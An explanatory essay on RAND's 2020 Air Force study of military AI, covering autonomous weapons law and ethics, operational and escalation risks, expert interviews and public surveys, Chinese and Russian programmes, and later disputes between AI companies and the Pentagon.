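# RAND's Air Force research on military AI: ethics, escalation and strategic stability

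## The Air Force's questions and the risks RAND identified

RAND Project AIR FORCE is a division of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organisation. It is the US Air Force's federally funded research and development centre for studies and analyses. The Air Force pays for the work, and RAND's researchers reach their own conclusions. Most of this work is practical. The division's publications cover pilot shortages, aircraft maintenance, enlisted pay and Space Force staffing, as well as how a war over Taiwan might stay below the nuclear level. Its researchers have also studied which uses of artificial intelligence (AI) in war are legal and ethical, and whether AI could make conflict between nuclear-armed states more likely or harder to stop.

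Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, took on the ethical side of that subject. The director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance resources at Air Force headquarters commissioned the study as a fiscal-year 2017 project. Seven authors did the research between October 2017 and September 2018 and delivered the report in October 2018. Public release came only in March 2020, and the authors warn in the preface that new organisations and policies had by then overtaken parts of the text. They had five questions to answer:

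1. Which significant military uses of AI exist already, or will probably emerge in the next 10–15 years?
2. What legal, moral or ethical problems do these uses raise?
3. What are China and Russia pursuing?
4. Do ethical or cultural limits give China, Russia or the United States a weakness that a rival could exploit?
5. How can the Air Force get the benefits while reducing the risks?

The fourth question shows why an air force would pay for research on ethics. The United States might lose a war if it holds back on military AI and its rivals do not.

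The study covered the 10–15 years after 2018, a period ending between 2028 and 2033. The researchers left out artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, because they thought it unlikely to produce anything like the rebellious superintelligence of the *Terminator* films in that time. The ethical arguments depend much less on the date than the technical chapters, which have aged. In 2018, the researchers could still write that human-level performance on language tasks was proving elusive.

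### Autonomy and the loop

Morgan and colleagues loosely define AI as computers performing tasks that normally need human intelligence, a definition they take from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. They rely more on the concept of autonomy, which they treat as a matter of degree. Nearly all real systems fall somewhere between automated machines, which follow a complete script of known rules, and fully autonomous ones, which are free to proceed without such rules.

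Engineers also distinguish autonomy in motion from autonomy at rest. The first describes machines that act in the physical world, such as a missile that circles an area, finds a target and hits it. The second describes software that sorts, analyses or advises. Morgan and colleagues think it is misleading to see the second kind as safer. Suppose a program ranks suspected targets from drone footage. An analyst passes the top entry to a superior, who passes it on again, and a commander orders the strike, believing that human judgement lies behind a choice of target that came largely from the software.

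The usual terms for human control of weapons come from Air Force Colonel John Boyd, who in the 1980s described combat decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A human is "in the loop" when the weapon may find and queue targets but cannot attack until an operator approves. A human is "on the loop" when the weapon can attack by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. When nobody can intervene, the human is "out of the loop" and the weapon is fully autonomous. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon kept this 2012 definition when it rewrote the policy in 2023.

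These categories describe how people use a weapon, and the hardware may be identical in all of them. A missile needs the same sensors and guidance to find a ship whether or not it then waits for permission, so the only difference may be the instruction to wait. On US Navy ships with the Aegis missile-defence system, a crew can push a button to switch from approving each shot to supervising. Even without a change of setting, a supervised weapon is fully autonomous in practice if an engagement runs faster than a person can react. The authors also warn that switching modes can be unsafe unless designers planned the controls from the start, and that a rival may be unable to tell which mode is active.

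### What is on the list

The centre of the report's ethical analysis is a list of eleven risks in three groups.

| Ethical and legal | Operational | Strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the law of armed conflict | Trust and reliability | A lower threshold for using force |
| Accountability and moral responsibility | Hacking, data poisoning and adversarial attacks | Escalation management |
| Human dignity | Accidents and emergent behaviour | Proliferation |
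| Human rights and privacy | | Strategic stability |

The team drew the list from interviews and from published work by campaigners, engineers, lawyers and officials. An entry therefore means that somebody has made a serious case for the worry. The list does not estimate how likely or severe each harm is, and its order has no significance. It therefore cannot answer a question that CNA (2018), another American defence research organisation, asked in August 2018, which was how the actual risks compare with the ones people commonly discuss. The list does do a good job of separating arguments that public debate about "killer robots" tends to run together, though RAND concedes that many risks could sit in more than one column. For example, a drone that mistakes a farmer for a gunman is both a reliability problem and a legal problem.

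### Ethical and legal arguments

The law of armed conflict is the set of international rules on conduct in war. Its principle of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to aim only at military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution requires attackers to take steps to avoid harming civilians.

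Critics argue that a fully autonomous weapon cannot obey these rules. Morgan and colleagues take this case mainly from Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. On distinction, the critics argue that fighters in a city often wear no uniform, so telling a frightened civilian from an attacker depends on reading posture and behaviour, which a machine cannot do. Their claim about proportionality is stronger, because they hold that weighing civilian lives against a military objective is a moral judgement made case by case, which better data cannot reduce to a calculation.

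Defenders answer that the critics have confused a type of weapon with some of its uses, since almost any weapon can be used illegally, depending on who uses it and where. They argue that an autonomous torpedo hunting warships in open ocean would encounter few civilians and require few hard judgements, and that the technology will improve. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the loop*, frame the legal question narrowly, as whether such weapons comply with the norms that states have already accepted to balance military necessity against humanity. The 2015 version of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which RAND used, similarly states that no rule bans autonomy in weapons and that autonomy might even help by making strikes more precise.

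The two sides are partly discussing different settings. The reply shows that some autonomous weapons could be lawful at sea or against an isolated radar station, but it does little to address the critics' original concern about crowded streets. Pentagon lawyers have since made the standard for such places more explicit. According to the Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual*, commanders and other decision-makers must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack. Anyone who relies on a machine to identify targets has to show how the machine applies that presumption. Morgan and colleagues expressly declined to settle the dispute.

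Accountability would remain a separate problem even if the machines were accurate. Blame and punishment deter wrongdoing, give somebody a reason to check that an attack is lawful, and establish who owes amends. Critics argue that punishing a machine makes no sense, and that it is hard to blame either the commander, who did not choose the particular target, or the programmer, who did not choose the battle. They add that the law of armed conflict has no equivalent of the negligence suits through which a civilian court might divide the liability.

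The Pentagon holds that the gap does not exist, because the law binds people and never weapons. People must not use an autonomous weapon where they expect excessive civilian harm, and their duty to take precautions may grow as the weapon does more by itself. Critics ask who counts as the user. The Pentagon answered more fully in its 2023 update of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, which requires everyone who authorises or directs the use of a weapon, or operates it, to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The manual's 2023 revision likewise refers to people who "plan, authorize or make other decisions" in attacks, wording that a commentator welcomed in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*.

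That helps establish who has duties, but it does not answer the harder half of the objection. If everyone in the chain took reasonable care and the weapon still did something nobody could have predicted, then nobody broke a duty, and there is no one to hold responsible for the deaths. The directive also applies only to the Pentagon. As Human Rights Watch pointed out, it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in using armed drones.

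Supporters of the argument from dignity say that a machine must not decide to kill even a soldier who is a lawful target, because only a being capable of moral judgement can grasp what it means to take a life. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, called killing by machine decision "death by algorithm". Some senior officers have similar concerns. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate in 2017 that it would not be reasonable to put robots in charge of deciding whether to take a life.

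Morgan and colleagues record the reply that human soldiers kill civilians out of fear and anger, which machines do not feel. Human Rights Watch counters that human compassion is among the best protections civilians have. Both claims are about consequences, so in principle somebody could test them by counting the dead. Even a perfect record by machines would not refute the dignity argument, because it does not depend on consequences. A more direct challenge to that argument is that landmines have no moral judgement either, so anyone who holds the principle strictly must also condemn many older weapons. Some campaigners are happy to do so. Morgan and colleagues call the matter too complex to resolve and note that people's conclusions depend on their underlying ethical theory.

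Other risks concern privacy and human rights away from the battlefield. Face recognition and large-scale data analysis help autocrats watch their populations and find dissidents. Convincing fake video can damage the shared facts that democracies rely on, and software trained on unrepresentative data may treat minorities unfairly. The argument is that military funding speeds the spread of all these tools. Morgan and colleagues offer no counterargument, but their account of the technology suggests one. They write that business demand drives most progress in AI and that armed forces will mostly adapt commercial products. If so, military spending may add little to a problem that would exist anyway.

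### Operational risks

A lawful weapon can still fail. The first group of failures comes from operators trusting a system too little or too much. Operators often cannot understand how modern AI systems reach their conclusions, and tests on a closed range may not predict how the systems will behave in a war. Operators who distrust such a system will misuse it or leave it unused. Those who trust it too much show automation bias, which means they accept the computer's answer without looking for evidence against it.

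RAND's main example is the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, and a US Navy jet, killing the pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory which Morgan and colleagues quote, found that a major factor was operators "trusting the system without question". Hawley (2008), in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*, put the two incidents at 18% of Patriot engagements. That rate is very high, though it implies only about eleven engagements.

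Automation bias is also an incomplete explanation, because it accounts for the failure to catch the error but not for the error itself. MIT Technology Review reported the physicist Theodore Postol's theory that neighbouring batteries picked up each other's radar signals and so generated false targets. In the Tornado's case, The National Interest's *Fact* relays an account that the British ultimately blamed a fault in the aircraft's own identification signal, while an unofficial version blamed the Patriot. The Army's investigators did not put most of the fault on the crews either. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* traces the crews' apparent shortcomings to decisions made years earlier by software engineers, testers, trainers and unit commanders. The Patriot had humans on the loop, which counts against the idea that human oversight of this kind makes a weapon safe. A researcher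 with more than 35 years' experience of the system warned in a paper for CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, that better technology does not make these lessons obsolete.

The second group of operational risks involves an enemy. Machine-learning systems derive their behaviour from examples, so an attacker can change that behaviour by tampering with the examples, which is called data poisoning. In a hypothetical case, an adversary slips pictures of its own missile launchers, labelled as lorries, into a targeting system's training data. The system might pass ordinary tests and then ignore launchers in the field. An adversarial attack instead alters what the trained system sees. Morgan and colleagues cite research in which a doctored stop sign became invisible to the kind of vision software used in self-driving cars. Cutting a system off from the internet does not fully protect it, because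 an attacker can reach it through suppliers. The authors give no battlefield example of poisoning, and they leave open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

Accidents can happen without an enemy causing them. The report's example is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems interacted at high speed and the Dow Jones share index fell sharply within minutes. An engineer who examined any one trading program might have found nothing wrong with it, because the danger arose from the way the programs responded to one another. Two rival fleets of autonomous weapons would pose the same danger, and neither side can test its machines against the other's secret ones.

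The analogy is plausible, but it can encourage fatalism about complex systems. Ding (2024), in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes a Patriot failure in the 1991 Gulf War, in which an Iraqi missile got through and killed 28 American soldiers. The cause was a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had already written a patch, but they gave the upgrade low priority because they doubted that operators would run the computer for so long without a restart. Better contact between the programmers and the soldiers might have prevented the accident, and some machine behaviour that looks unpredictable may also have fixable causes.

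### Strategic risks

The remaining risks concern relations between states. Explaining them requires some terms from *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), an earlier Project AIR FORCE study that Morgan also led. The Air Force asked RAND for the study after a 2004 war game escalated out of control, surprising both players and controllers. *Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers significant. These lines are easy to miss because they exist in people's minds.

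Deliberate escalation is a choice, as when Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War. The remedy is deterrence, which means persuading an opponent that a step would leave it worse off, either by threatening punishment or by showing that the step would fail. Inadvertent escalation happens when a side acts intentionally but does not realise that its opponent will see the act as an escalation. In Bosnia in 1995, NATO planners chose cruise missiles for one target for purely practical reasons, and Serbian leaders read the choice as a major escalation. Deterrence does not help in such cases because nobody has decided to escalate, so each side has to learn what the other would see as escalation. Accidental escalation starts with something that leaders never intended. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake, the British raided Berlin the next night, and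 the exchange contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities. Training, discipline and reliable equipment reduce the risk of such accidents but do not remove it.

AI could plausibly feed all three kinds of escalation, and Morgan and colleagues report fears of a "Flash War", in which opposing machines act faster than diplomats can. They mention inadvertent and accidental escalation together, but the older distinction between them is worth keeping. A drone that fires because of a software fault causes accidental escalation. Escalation is inadvertent when a drone patrols exactly as ordered, but in a place the other side considers off limits, and improving the drone's software won't prevent that.

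The entry on thresholds uses the word in another sense, for the point at which leaders decide to use force at all. If machines replace soldiers, leaders risk fewer of their own people and may use force sooner, and the additional wars would harm civilians.

Proliferation is the spread of these weapons to more states and to terrorists or criminals. Private companies do much of the research, publish a good deal of it and give away software tools, and the same components have civilian and military uses. The fear is that somebody could combine a small drone, face-recognition software and an explosive charge, each of which can be obtained separately. Researchers who signed a 2015 open letter predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". RAND cites the precedent of cyber weapons, which more than 30 countries had military programmes to develop or use by 2018. The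 comparison probably overstates how fast autonomous weapons would spread, because each armed drone needs an airframe and a munition, while code can be copied for free.

Strategic stability, the last entry, rests on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. As long as both sides have it, neither gains by striking first. AI that could find all of an enemy's launchers would remove that assurance. Even AI that couldn't find them all might be destabilizing, because a government that believes its launchers are exposed has a reason to use them before it loses them. *Dangerous Thresholds* describes the same "use-or-lose" pressure in new nuclear states, whose small arsenals could not yet survive a first strike.

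## What interviewed experts and surveyed Americans said

Morgan and colleagues interviewed 29 specialists and then surveyed Americans online to gauge how widely people shared worries about military AI.

### The interviews

The team found candidates through published work, news articles, its own knowledge and suggestions from the Air Force, and invited about 30 people. It interviewed 24 of them under a formal protocol. It spoke informally with five more who became available later, but left those conversations out of its statistics. Of the 24, 17 were experts on AI, five on China and four on Russia, with two people counted under both AI and China. Seven had served in the armed forces, and 23 were men.

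The experts most often named faster decisions as a benefit (13 mentions) and decisions made too fast as a risk (7 mentions). Both can be true, since speed helps in a dogfight but may be disastrous in a standoff. Morgan and colleagues add that slow decisions often aren't what delays an operation, because moving people and equipment takes far longer. They also point out that in a crisis the United States may want its opponent to have more time to back down.

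The ranking also depends on the question. When interviewers asked specifically about ethics, 11 experts named the risk of a machine making a decision that a person should make, and nine named too much trust in the machine. Excessive speed topped the general list with only seven mentions.

The researchers then used a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to check whether the answers were related. It is near 1 when people who name one item tend to name the others too, and near 0 when one answer doesn't help predict the rest. The score for benefits was 0.75, which the team took to mean that the experts saw the benefits as more or less interchangeable. That score could also be high because some experts simply gave longer lists, but longer lists should have raised the score for risks too, which was only 0.13.

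So the experts agreed much less about what might go wrong. A further analysis looked for risks that the same people tended to mention together, and found three loose clusters:

- dangerous errors, including hacking, bad data and a failure to tell a threat from a glitch;
- a greater chance of war, through arms races, hasty decisions or the lower cost of fighting;
- overconfidence in the results, including the use of systems before full safety testing.

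These clusters accounted for 46% of the variation in the answers. Twenty-four people are far too few for this kind of analysis, and interviewing a few different experts might have produced different clusters. Each expert also defined AI somewhat differently, and their time frames ranged from 0 to 30 years, so two experts who both mentioned escalation could have been thinking of next year's drones and the machines of 2048. The team recognised the problem and ran no regressions. The interviews are good evidence that informed people held these worries in 2018, but poor evidence of how common each worry was.

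### From a missile scenario to a survey question

In the second half of each interview, the expert discussed a few of ten short scenarios. One concerned a missile that homes in on air-defence radar. An operator marks out a target area, and the missile flies there and circles for a long time while it searches. By default a human must approve an attack, but the missile also has a mode in which it attacks without approval.

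The scenario has three versions. In the first, several missiles fly to a large military base some miles from any civilian buildings and wait for approval. In the second, the missiles lose contact with the pilots, switch to autonomous mode and attack any radar that turns on in the area. The third is the same as the second, except that the base is near homes and schools.

To make a survey that anyone could answer, the team cut its scenarios to single sentences and tested them on about 30 RAND employees. It turned the missile scenario into three statements about what it is "ethically permissible" for the US military to do. Almost 70% of survey respondents objected to missiles that search for and destroy targets without human authorisation, and about 17% accepted them. When the targets were close to civilians, 72% objected and 15% accepted. When the missiles required human authorisation, the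 result roughly reversed, with a large majority in favour.

Respondents' answers depended heavily on authorisation and hardly at all on the presence of civilians. This is odd, because danger to civilians is the main reason for caution under the law of armed conflict. Perhaps most people who cared about civilians had already objected to the first version.

The short sentences also left out that the missile was hunting radars, that an officer had chosen the area, and that the missile acted alone only after losing contact. The statement didn't explain what counts as authorisation, so a respondent could reasonably think that an officer's decision to launch the missile into a chosen area was enough. The results show a strong wish for human permission, but they don't settle whether people want it for each launch or for each target.

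### Who answered

The team ran the survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small amounts for short online tasks. Each respondent received $0.71 for answering 26 questions about military AI and nine about themselves, which took about ten minutes. The report's summary puts the number of respondents at about 2,500, but its technical appendix records 2,047 responses. The team discarded the fastest and slowest tenth, along with those who gave the same answer throughout or skipped most of the questions, which left 1,586.

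The survey respondents had chosen to take part, so they were not a random sample of Americans. About 53% had a four-year degree, compared with 30% of the country; 6% were Hispanic, compared with 18%; and 44% were Democrats, compared with 31%. Morgan and colleagues quote a margin of error of 2 percentage points for two of the questions, but that covers only the chance variation in a random sample, not the differences between people who do paid tasks online and people who don't.

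The sample had too many Democrats, who were warier of autonomy than Republicans, and this makes the public look more cautious than it is. It also had too many men (56%), who were more accepting than women, which has the opposite effect. The direction of opinion on missiles that strike without authorisation is still fairly reliable, because every group by party, sex, age or service averaged below the midpoint of the five-point scale.

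### What respondents accepted

| Use by the US military | Agree | Disagree | Average (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that locates enemy targets | 87% | 6% | 4.26 |
| Autonomous weapons when the enemy is winning with them | 67% | 13% | 3.82 |
| Armed drone swarm attacking enemy combatants | 45% | 33% | 3.15 |
| Autonomous weapons when the enemy is winning without them | 40% | 36% | 3.05 |
| Missiles striking without human authorisation | 17% | almost 70% | 2.20 |

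A majority of respondents (53%) wanted the United States to work with other countries to ban autonomous weapons, and 63% supported continued investment in AI for military use. At least 16% must have held both views, which are compatible because a ban on autonomous weapons would leave most military AI untouched. Most respondents (63%) also thought autonomous weapons would be more accurate than humans, but 57% considered them ethically prohibited because nobody can hold them accountable, so many evidently did not think greater accuracy resolved the moral objection.

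Target-finding software was the most accepted use on the survey, with 87% approval. The most rejected was making fake videos of foreign leaders in compromising situations. Over 76% objected to it, more than objected to unauthorised missile strikes near civilians, although neither the software nor the videos involve firing a weapon. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the approval for target-finding software may reflect automation bias. That inference seems weak, because the survey statement described a program that analyses data, and people can think that permissible without trusting everything the program produces.

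The report's appendix does not support the main text's claim that respondents with military experience felt more strongly than others that autonomous weapons should be banned. People with military experience, people with government experience and people with neither all averaged between 3.45 and 3.55 on that question, and the difference is not statistically significant. Respondents with military or government experience were more willing than the rest to accept missiles that strike without authorisation. They also expected autonomous weapons to make more mistakes, but had more faith in the military's testing.

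### Would wars with autonomous weapons escalate?

Morgan and colleagues draw a much bolder conclusion from the two questions about losing a battle. Respondents disliked autonomous weapons, but less so when US forces were losing, and much less when the enemy was using such weapons. Morgan and colleagues argue that if people in all countries feel this way, wars will tend to escalate when both sides have autonomous weapons.

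The first step of that argument, that the prospect of defeat weakens people's scruples, is weak. It rests on a comparison between the 40% who accepted autonomous weapons in a losing battle and the 17% who accepted missiles without authorisation. But the two statements differ in more than the state of the battle. One is about "autonomous weapons" in general, which might be defensive, and the other is explicitly about missiles that destroy targets without human permission. The statement about a drone swarm attacking enemy combatants is at least as good a baseline. It did not mention losing and 45% accepted it, so on that comparison the threat of defeat did not increase support.

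The second step is a much better comparison because the two statements about losing differ only in whether the enemy is winning "with" or "without" autonomous weapons. Changing that one word raised support from 40% to 67%. Respondents saw both statements, so some may have noticed the contrast and adjusted their answers, though that alone is unlikely to explain a 27-point gap. A survey experiment avoids this problem by giving different people different versions, as *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) did to vary how much autonomy a system had.

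So Americans probably do think that an enemy's use of autonomous weapons makes US use of them more acceptable. That makes it plausible that public opinion would not stop a US government from responding in kind, but it doesn't show that escalation is likely. The survey covered only Americans, who judged whether an act was permissible without facing any consequences themselves. A commander has to decide whether the act is wise, and orders, lawyers and fear of the enemy's next move all affect that decision. Matching an enemy's weapon may also lead to a stalemate, or deter the enemy from using it in the first place.

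### Earlier and later polls

Under the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899, people in war remain under the protection of "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. Some lawyers and campaigners argue that the clause already forbids autonomous weapons if the public abhors them. This argument depends heavily on how polls are worded. *How to Engage the Public* (2015), a paper on surveys about military drones and autonomous weapons, warned that many such surveys were open to bias, for instance because their questions covered particular uses rather than what is distinctive about the technology. RAND's survey consists mostly of questions about particular uses. The results show how much context matters, but no single figure can represent "the public conscience".

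RAND had two earlier surveys to build on. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans about completely autonomous weapons, and 55% opposed them. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported that opposition was highest among active-duty troops, at 73% according to Morgan and colleagues. That figure deserves little weight because a sample of 1,000 adults can include only a handful of serving troops, and RAND's larger survey did not reproduce the pattern. In 2016 Michael Horowitz surveyed 1,043 people through Mechanical Turk. They became more supportive if they feared that others were developing the weapons or thought that US troops needed them for protection.

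Later polls found the same pattern. In a 2018 survey by researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, 30% of adult internet users wanted AI developed for warfare and 39% did not. If adversaries were already developing it, 45% were in favour and 25% against. A 2025 Gallup poll found 48% opposed to developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% in favour, and opinion again shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The percentages are not comparable because the pollsters asked different questions. But opinion shifted in the same direction in surveys spanning nine years, with and without Mechanical Turk, so the finding is well supported.

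The demand for human permission has held up too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI MC AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 53% of Americans said the military should "definitely" require human approval before an AI system can use lethal force, and another 20% said "probably". The group campaigns for AI regulation, though an outside firm, Morning Consult, interviewed the 2,200 adults. In February, the same firm had polled 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, whose *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 49% would research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them and 21% favoured deployment. That is close to the mix of investment and restraint that RAND found in 2018.

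### Technologists, companies and the Pentagon

AI researchers have been warier of military AI than the public. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They had little trust in national militaries and overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected less to other military work, such as logistics.

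The Pentagon had already met this resistance over Project Maven, which it launched in 2017 to detect objects in drone footage automatically. Over 4,000 Google employees reportedly signed a letter opposing the company's involvement, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. Morgan and colleagues noted that this wording still allowed, among other things, weapons meant to damage equipment, and that Google was still offering cloud services to special operations forces.

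They concluded that the Pentagon had a "deficit of trust" to repair. They advised it to survey the public regularly, talk with technologists, and publicise its existing safeguards, including its directive on autonomous weapons and, as far as practical, its testing. Officials should also stress that most of their AI work went into defensive systems and data analysis. At least the advice on surveys had some effect, since RAND later invited Americans to take a survey on the ethics of Pentagon AI, funded by the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

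The last piece of advice does not fit Maven, the case that prompted it. Maven was data analysis, the kind of work that 87% of RAND's respondents accepted, and Google's engineers objected anyway. Telling them that the Pentagon mostly did data analysis would hardly have persuaded them. More broadly, the advice treats distrust as a communication problem, so it is little help when the two sides understand each other well and disagree about who should set the limits.

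In February 2025 Google removed the list of excluded uses, including weapons, from its AI principles. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, fought the deal from inside before leaving. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* recounts that the laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, insisted that the principles "haven't changed". Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned over current military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. In 2018, by contrast, a staff protest had ended a contract.

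Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, worked with the Pentagon but kept terms prohibiting lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the sequence of events from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". In February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

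Polls taken during the dispute favoured the company. In the February poll, 53% said firms should have the right to restrict such uses, while 29% said they must give the military full access. ITIF also found that 67% thought companies had a responsibility to set limits even when the government disagrees. The opposing argument is that elected governments, not firms, should decide what a nation's armed forces may do within the law.

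Courts have split over the designation. In August a federal judge in California found it to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a different law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing military functions. The Pentagon's case, that it could not trust Anthropic, reverses RAND's 2018 worry that technologists did not trust the Pentagon. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, and on 20 November *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably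 rehear the case.

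## What documents show about the United States, China and Russia

The Air Force had also asked what China and Russia were building, and whether ethical limits gave the United States, China or Russia a weakness that a rival could exploit. Morgan and colleagues relied mostly on published documents. For China they read defence white papers, strategic guidance, textbooks on campaign planning and many research procurement notices from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. For Russia they used speeches, news reports and military journals. Both governments had also submitted position papers to the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The team read classified sources only to avoid making false statements about foreign programmes, and published nothing from them.

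These documents are evidence of different things. A position paper shows what a government wants other governments to hear. A procurement notice is written less for show, so a request for software that can tell warships from civilian ships is good evidence that somebody in the Chinese navy wanted it, but not evidence that the software works or was delivered. Russian claims probably deserve the most skepticism. For example, the claim that a Russian "combat module" could identify targets and make decisions by itself came from Kalashnikov, the company that makes it.

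The Pentagon publishes its policy on autonomous weapons, but as of 2018 China and Russia had published nothing comparable. They may have had no restraints, or they may have had some and kept them secret.

### Programmes and stated restraints in 2018

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main efforts | Image analysis, logistics, experimental aircraft, anti-ship missiles | Drones and swarms, combining sensor data, advice for commanders | Ground robots, air defence, electronic warfare, disinformation |
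| Strengths | Long experience, thorough testing, allies | State money, access to data, compliant companies | An arms industry that responds quickly to orders |
| Weaknesses | Wary commanders, reluctant technology firms | Corruption, divided bureaucracy, too few specialists | Small budget, emigration, little competition |
| Stated restraint | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | A ban on a narrowly defined class of weapon | Human control, on terms that each state sets |

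American restraint owed a lot to accidents and disappointing projects. In the early 1990s, the Navy briefly configured a version of the Tomahawk missile to circle, search for ships and attack them unaided. It never used the missile that way, and withdrew it for fear of hitting the wrong ship. The X-47B, an experimental drone, landed itself on an aircraft carrier in 2013 and refuelled in flight in 2015, but the Navy cancelled it because of its cost and poor stealth. Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles, entered service. During a 1996 exercise, a Japanese Phalanx shot down the American aircraft towing its practice target, though the crew ejected and survived.

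Planning software met much less resistance. In 1990 and 1991, a program called DART helped plan the movement of troops and equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia. The head of the Pentagon's research agency concluded that the program had repaid 30 years of the agency's spending on AI. Project Maven was helping analysts in the fight against Islamic State within six months of its start.

The main written restraint is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2017 and 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". Morgan and colleagues call the directive the most advanced public policy of its kind in the world, which was probably true, but it doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. It is also an internal policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress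 or any other country.

Morgan and colleagues knew of no fully autonomous Chinese weapons except ships' guns similar to Phalanx, though a software change could probably have made several other systems autonomous. The PLA was funding research on drone swarms that would attack aircraft carriers, and China was developing stealthy attack drones that might have to operate without a radio link. The Chinese defence ministry compared AI to a "digital staff officer" that could help decide when and where to attack.

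The Chinese Communist Party had its own reasons to be cautious about autonomous weapons. In 2017 the authorities shut down two chatbots that had said they did not love the Party, and Party leaders are unlikely to want similar surprises from a weapon. But leaders who distrust their junior officers might prefer machines they control directly, so the same desire for control could lead them to give weapons more autonomy as the machines become reliable.

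An American general put China's spending on AI systems at $12 billion in 2017, and Morgan and colleagues compare this with the $7.4 billion that the Pentagon spent on all emerging technologies. The Chinese figure seems to cover the whole country, while the American figure covers only one government department. The comparison therefore leaves out spending by American companies, which Morgan and colleagues say were doing the most innovative research.

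Russia had the largest gap between ambition and means. President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and a government committee wanted 30% of military equipment to be robotic by 2025. Yet the state had spent only about $36 million a year on AI projects over the previous decade, not counting secret military work. The Uran-9, an unmanned tank, reportedly did badly in tests in Syria. Russia had not yet fielded a long-endurance armed drone like the American Predator, which had been in combat since 2001. Morgan and colleagues expected Russia to rely on cheaper tools such as fake video and automated propaganda, and perhaps to use the AI it had more recklessly.

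Ethics was a low priority for Russia. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at CNA, told the team that Russia was "not looking at [AI] as an ethics issue" while its autonomous military systems were still so limited. In Geneva, Russia said humans should keep control of weapons, but that each state should decide how. It also suggested that an algorithm could count as human control because a human had written it, a standard that would permit nearly any weapon. Even so, the experts doubted Russia would take people out of the loop entirely. One interviewee pointed to 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false.

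### China's proposed ban

China took a position in Geneva that looked much stricter. In 2018 its delegation called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but its position paper gave such a weapon five basic characteristics:

- it carries a lethal payload;
- no human intervenes at any point in its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
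- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, it is hard to find one that qualifies. The ban would not cover the Aegis missile-defence system, because its crew can switch it off. Nor would it cover a circling missile that nobody can recall, unless the missile also learns. The fourth characteristic makes the ban nearly redundant, since the law of armed conflict already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

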